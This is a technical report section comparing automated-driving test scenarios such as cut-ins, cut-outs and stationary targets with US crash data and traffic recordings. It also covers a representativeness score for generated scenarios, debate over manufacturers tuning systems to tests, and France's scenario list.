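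The scenarios match real crashes better for driver assistance on motorways. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) grouped American crash reports by shared features. One group consisted mainly of rear-end collisions on motorways with little or no injury. Many of the cars were Teslas, often with damage to the front of the Tesla and the rear of the other vehicle. Another pattern falls outside the three scenario classes. When a motorway crash damaged a car along its whole left side, the car had hit a fixed object in 87 per cent of cases. This suggests that the car left its lane and scraped a barrier, a fault that braking tests would not have revealed.

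### What deployed automated vehicles hit, and what hits them

American companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA since 2021. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,437 light-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system (ADS) had been driving at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

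| Crash type | Share | Role of the ADS vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 31% | Another vehicle hit it from behind in 97% |
| Angle or sideswipe, same direction | 21% | The other vehicle struck it in 94% |
| Backing and miscellaneous | 20% | Something backed into it in 67% |
| Forward impact without another moving vehicle | 10% | It hit an object, person, animal or parked vehicle |
| Crossing, turning and opposite-direction | 16% | Not broken down |

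An ADS vehicle ran into the rear of another vehicle only 12 times, and in six of those crashes a safety driver had deliberately switched the system off before impact. In about 60 per cent of the crashes with the ADS engaged, the ADS vehicle was standing still.

*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) assigned 322 crashes to NHTSA's scenario types, and the most common, at 33 per cent, was "lead vehicle stopped". This label does not show which vehicle was automated. In most of these crashes it was presumably the stopped one, whereas in the stationary-target test the automated vehicle approaches a stationary target. Crashes at junctions were less common but did more damage, with at least moderate damage to 40 per cent of the automated vehicles involved.

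In a rear-end crash between two human drivers, one strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck drivers is 1. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a ratio of 0.12 for driverless vehicles in rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow-away or an airbag deployment, or about one striking vehicle for every eight struck. The 95 per cent interval is 0.05 to 0.23.

This ratio would be misleading if automated vehicles braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often. Jang sees no sign of this, because automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones (52 against 65 per cent). This is weak evidence, since a vehicle hit while braking hard is still moving. Crash rates are more informative. Per mile, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they did human-driven cars, although there were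 only 13 such crashes and the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, based on two crashes.

These results may mean that the scenarios test something good systems already do well, and that testers should spend their time elsewhere. They could also mean that systems do well because developers have practised these situations for years, in which case dropping the tests would let old faults return. Crash counts cannot show which explanation is right without a comparable fleet whose developers never used such tests. NHTSA's investigation of Avride, whose cars allegedly failed to stop for stopped vehicles, is a reason to keep the tests for now.

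Conflicts at city junctions make up much of the rest. T-bone and angle crashes were the largest group for Waymo's driverless cars, although their rate was 61 per cent below that of human drivers. Jang found that the share of crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path was only 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The two findings are compatible, because an angle crash can also happen when both vehicles drive straight on. Jang's figure is less certain than the rear-end ratio because a language model assigned the crash types from the companies' descriptions.

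Minor incidents also distort the raw counts. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 159 of 736 automated-vehicle crashes were ones that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. T-bone and angle crashes made up 12 per cent of the 736 but 28 per cent of the 159, while the share of backing crashes fell from 13 to 4 per cent. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting, so the mix of reported crashes will change even if the vehicles drive as before.

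### How often cut-ins and cut-outs happen

Cut-ins are routine on busy roads. The highD drone recordings of German motorways contain about 45,000 km of driving, according to *Why Studying Cut-ins?* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Dividing this distance by the counts from de Gelder and Op den Camp gives one cut-in every 15 km. But de Gelder and Op den Camp ignored the last 100 m of each vehicle's path, about 11,000 km in total, so cut-ins could be as frequent as one every 11 km. Drivers in *CAN Coach* (2021), an experiment with a system that coaches drivers on their following distance, met far fewer cut-ins on a remote motorway.

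| Source | Traffic | Cut-ins | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CAN Coach* | Remote motorway | 2.6 per driver | 3 an hour |
| de Gelder and colleagues | One route, mostly motorway | 289 in 63 hours | 5 an hour |
| de Gelder and Op den Camp | German motorways | 2,992 in 34,000–45,000 km | 7–9 an hour at 100 km/h |
| Alhuraish and colleagues | American motorways and main roads, ahead of Waymo cars | 706 in 65 hours of excerpts | 11 an hour |

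The last rate applies to ordinary driving only if the 9-second excerpts are a random sample of it, which is doubtful because the dataset is meant for studying interactions.

Most cut-ins are easy. De Gelder and Op den Camp found 362 that were demanding enough to simulate, or one every 94 to 124 km. Cut-outs were about as common as cut-ins, but one that exposed a slower vehicle came only every 42 to 55 km, and that vehicle was usually still moving. This data gives no usable frequency for the regulation's cut-out, in which the lead vehicle exposes a stationary vehicle, so estimating the expected number of crashes from a pass rate in that test would require another source.

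The number of cut-ins counted depends heavily on the definition used. *CitySim* (2022), which presents drone recordings from the United States and elsewhere, counts 5,468 cut-ins in highD, 83 per cent more than de Gelder and Op den Camp found in the same recordings. Two of CitySim's own sites had 8,873, and two Californian motorways recorded in an older dataset, NGSIM, had 2,907. CitySim's sites also had more cut-ins with a short TTC than the German motorways in highD.

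None of this shows that drivers in one country cut in more than drivers in another. The recordings differ in length, traffic density and road layout, and a site next to a busy slip road will have many cut-ins in any country. A fair comparison would need the same definition of a cut-in, the same kind of road and a count per kilometre at similar traffic densities. The studies of Japanese and German traffic mentioned earlier compare parameter values, which is easier than comparing rates but doesn't show how often drivers cut in.

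Frequencies also depend on which vehicle is behind the intruder. Alhuraish and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers at similar speeds, between 40 and 65 km/h, and the gaps were still shorter ahead of the Waymo cars (a median of 7.5 m against 9.3 m). But the difference does not extend to the closest cut-ins:

| Gap as the intruder enters the lane | Ahead of Waymo cars | Ahead of human drivers |
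|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9% | 14% |
| 5–10 m | 59% | 37% |
| 10 m or more | 32% | 48% |

A test set that copied the human figures would therefore contain too many extremely close cut-ins and too few moderately close ones. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that traffic simulators use separate gap distributions for automated vehicles. The distributions would also need regular updates, because drivers may behave differently once automated cars are common.

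### A measure of representativeness

Checking frequencies one parameter at a time can miss unrealistic combinations like those described earlier. In 2022, de Gelder and colleagues therefore proposed a single score for comparing complete scenarios.

The score uses the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each set of scenarios is a heap of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. Suppose two recorded cut-ins have gaps of 10 and 20 m and two generated ones have gaps of 12 and 24 m. Matching them with the least movement shifts one gap by 2 m and the other by 4 m, so the distance is the average, 3 m. With more than one parameter, the calculation matches whole scenarios, so wrong combinations of values also increase the distance.

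A generator could get a short distance by copying the recordings. To prevent this, de Gelder and colleagues split the recorded events at random, used 80 per cent to generate new scenarios and kept 20 per cent for testing. The score is

score = D(test, generated) + 0.25 × (D(test, generated) − D(training, generated))

where D is the distance and a lower score is better. Suppose a generator's scenarios are 1.2 from the test events and 1.0 from the training events. The score is 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.25. A generator that nearly copies the training events might have distances of 1.1 and 0.1, which give 1.35, so it does worse although it is closer to the test events.

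The cut-in data contained 289 recorded events, 231 for training and 58 for testing. Each event was described by the intruder's speed and sideways position at 50 moments, plus the duration, the ego vehicle's initial speed and the initial gap, which makes 103 numbers. Because that is far too many for 231 events, singular value decomposition was used to reduce them to a few typical patterns of variation. Three patterns gave the best score. The score was calculated after generating 10,000 cut-ins, and the process was repeated with 200 random splits.

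| Description of the cut-in | Median score, with four ways of estimating frequencies |
|---|---|
| Three patterns derived from the recordings | 1.28–1.33 |
| Five fixed parameters, with the intruder at constant speed | 1.67–1.71 |

The description of the manoeuvre affected the score much more than the statistical method did. Treating the three patterns as independent gave a slightly better score than estimating them jointly, probably because 231 events are too few for the more complex estimate. For lead-vehicle deceleration, the fixed description did even worse, scoring at least 2.31 compared with 0.84 for the best alternative.

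To check the score, de Gelder and colleagues created artificial traffic so that they would know its true frequencies. Across different numbers of patterns, the correlation between the score for cut-ins and the true distance was 0.987 with the penalty for copying and 0.824 without it.

The score ranks methods but has no pass mark, so a result of 1.28 does not mean that the cut-ins are good enough for approval. Scores for cut-ins and decelerations are not comparable. The score is also not very sensitive to rare dangerous events. With 58 test events, one dangerous cut-in has less than 2 per cent of the weight, so a generator could miss all such cases and still score well. De Gelder and colleagues add that their method is unlikely to generate a reckless cut-in if the recordings contain none.

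### Simplifications in the staged manoeuvres

Most tests involve the ego vehicle and one other vehicle, or two others in a cut-out. This seems reasonable, since 69 per cent of the human involvements in the insurance institute's data were in two-vehicle crashes and only 16 per cent were in crashes with three or more vehicles, although these figures count only the vehicles that collided. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and the car behind runs into it, the pedestrian is not counted.

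The most important vehicle missing from the scenarios is the one behind the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle slows from 120 to 80 km/h for a cut-in, and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by 11.1 m/s × 1.5 s = 16.7 m. A driver who was following half a second behind has no gap left, although the ego vehicle would have passed the test on an otherwise empty track. Crash reports give more direct evidence against this simplification than against the others, since other drivers usually hit automated vehicles from behind.

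Many studies describe a cut-in with only two numbers. Li and colleagues, for instance, use the gap and closing speed at the moment of the lane change. The representativeness scores suggest that such descriptions lose a good deal of detail, and by assuming constant speed they leave out drivers who brake after cutting in. The United Nations track tests include intruders that accelerate or brake, so this problem affects the avoidance formula and many simulations more than the track tests. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend also replaying some recorded events in full to check whether the simplified version is still adequate.

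In the 2022 study, the intruder follows a path fixed in advance and does not react to the ego vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues consider this adequate for cut-ins but not for situations in which the other driver responds to the ego vehicle. Even in a cut-in, it can make the test too hard, because a real driver might abandon the lane change on noticing that the car behind is not slowing. It can also make the test too easy, because a real driver might cut in closer, expecting an automated car to give way. A simulated driver who reacts would be more realistic, but the result would then depend on how well that driver's behaviour was modelled.

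The scenarios use a straight, dry road in daylight. A dry road is a fair choice for the places in the insurance data, where only 5 per cent of human crash involvements happened on wet surfaces. But those places are in Arizona, California and Texas, which are poor guides to road conditions in Norway. Daylight is harder to justify, since 27 per cent of the human involvements and 41 per cent of Waymo's happened in the dark. Jang also cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which matched crashes of automated and assisted vehicles with those of human-driven vehicles. The automated and assisted vehicles had fewer accidents under most conditions, but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk.

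Specifying conditions in more detail only helps if the test can reproduce their effects. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that rain has to be a parameter if the simulator models how rain affects the system. Weather has no effect on the results in a simulator with perfect sensors and unlimited grip.

The usual stationary target is a soft car, but Wiacek found that ADS vehicles seldom drive into parked cars. Of 144 forward impacts, 111 were with stationary objects or in a leftover category, 21 were with people or animals, and 12 were with parked vehicles. Most of the object impacts were probably minor. Teoh and colleagues, who excluded private property and incidents such as driving over small debris, counted only nine crashes into fixed objects up to the end of 2024 and thought that at most two were serious enough to report. The figures still suggest that testers should use awkward objects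 such as chains, poles and low barriers as well as the soft car.

### Can manufacturers tune a system to the tests?

Critics argue that a manufacturer who knows the tests can prepare for them without making the system safer in general. This can happen if the manufacturer tunes the software to the shape of the standard soft target, or to the few speeds that a test site normally uses, because the software may then pass without responding reliably to other shapes or speeds. Tuning it to handle every combination in the published cut-in range, however, makes it better at cut-ins, which is the purpose of the test.

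Defenders reply that the authority chooses the values under UN Regulation No. 157, so there is no short list to memorise. DGITM, at the French transport ministry, likewise mentions random selection of the concrete scenarios. How much this helps depends on the number of runs. If a system fails in a share p of the allowed combinations, the chance that n random runs all miss the fault is

(1 − p)^n

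If a system fails in 5 per cent of combinations, ten randomly chosen runs have a 60 per cent chance of missing the fault, and 45 runs reduce that chance to 10 per cent. Random choice is therefore good at detecting a system that works at only a few settings, but it can easily miss a narrow weakness.

A second criticism is that no list contains every rare event. Even the nine groups in the American typology, which came from national crash data and were meant to describe the whole crash population, account for only 89 per cent of police-reported crashes and 94 per cent of fatal ones. Swanson and colleagues estimate that about 5 million crashes a year fall into these groups, which leaves roughly 600,000 outside them. A list of three or four motorway scenarios will leave out far more.

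Defenders argue that the tests are a minimum. A system that fails one has a serious fault, but the manufacturer of a system that passes must still consider everything reasonably foreseeable. This is a good argument as long as regulators and the public treat a pass that way. It fails if a manufacturer advertises the pass as proof of safety, or if an overworked authority checks little else.

Criticism about interactions between several road users is harder to answer, because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. If five parameters with ten values each describe one other vehicle, there are 100,000 combinations, and two such vehicles give 10 billion. Defenders of the scenarios can point to simulation and to the road test in ordinary traffic that follows the track tests. Simulation can cover a useful sample of these combinations if the simulated drivers behave credibly. A road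 test of a few hours will include plenty of ordinary interactions but very few dangerous ones.

Tests that copy average traffic are mostly easy, so the case for using harder tests is stronger than the case against them. Only 12 per cent of the cut-ins in highD had a clearly slower intruder and a headway under 2 seconds. Some critics call the harder tests too extreme, as commentators said of Dongchedi's motorway trial, but the results mislead only if someone reads the failure rate as a crash rate without the weighting that Feng and colleagues used.

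### The French scenario list

In its September 2024 paper, the French ministry's DGITM tried to reconcile a short list of scenarios with the endless variety of real traffic. It counted about ten "essential" scenarios in the European and United Nations approach, on which every system must be tested, and a few dozen broader ones that supplement them. The French lists themselves have no regulatory force.

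Engineers generate many more scenarios by describing a scene in layers, such as the road, the other users and their manoeuvres, and combining the possible values. This produces great variety, but DGITM acknowledges that this method cannot establish that the designers have included every foreseeable scenario, that the system has a response to each one, or that each response is safe enough.

DGITM intends the short list only as a spot check of what a system's designers have considered. If the system's operating conditions include a listed scenario that the designers never considered, the authority has good reason to suspect that they overlooked others too. DGITM warns against treating a safe response to every listed scenario as a demonstration of safety, because the regulator would then be responsible for having chosen the right scenarios.

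The experts at the ministry's seminar took seven approaches to the problem. They considered driving examinations, accident data, encounters between two vehicles at junctions, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists away from junctions, and scenes that call for extra caution. They also considered courtesy, such as slowing to let someone merge, and secondary accidents, in which the response to one road user endangers another. One such accident would be a driver running into an automated car that has braked for a cut-in. The resulting lists went beyond the existing ones, which is some evidence that the existing lists had gaps.

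Within each family, the manufacturer would identify the most severe cases, which DGITM calls the "severity envelope", and show that the system handles them. This saves many tests because a system that copes with the worst cases should also cope with milder ones, but it assumes that difficulty rises steadily towards the edge of the range. The simulations described earlier contradict this assumption, since slower lane changes sometimes caused side collisions and the hardest cut-outs were not those with the shortest distance to the obstacle. A manufacturer therefore has to search inside the range as well to find the most severe cases.

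Feedback from vehicles in service is supposed to reveal scenarios that the lists and generators miss. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), Stefano Ammirati, advocacy director of the international motoring federation FIA, similarly said that the "true test" of the new United Nations rules would come from operational experience.

In American reports of automated-vehicle crashes, the companies write the descriptions themselves, and these can obscure what happened. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model that Jang used to read the descriptions identified only seven of these. Teoh and colleagues had to read every description to work out the type of crash, and they recommend that NHTSA add a standard crash-type code like the one in its other databases. To help improve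 a cut-in or cut-out test, a report would also need to include the gap, both vehicles' speeds and the moment when the other vehicle began to move sideways.
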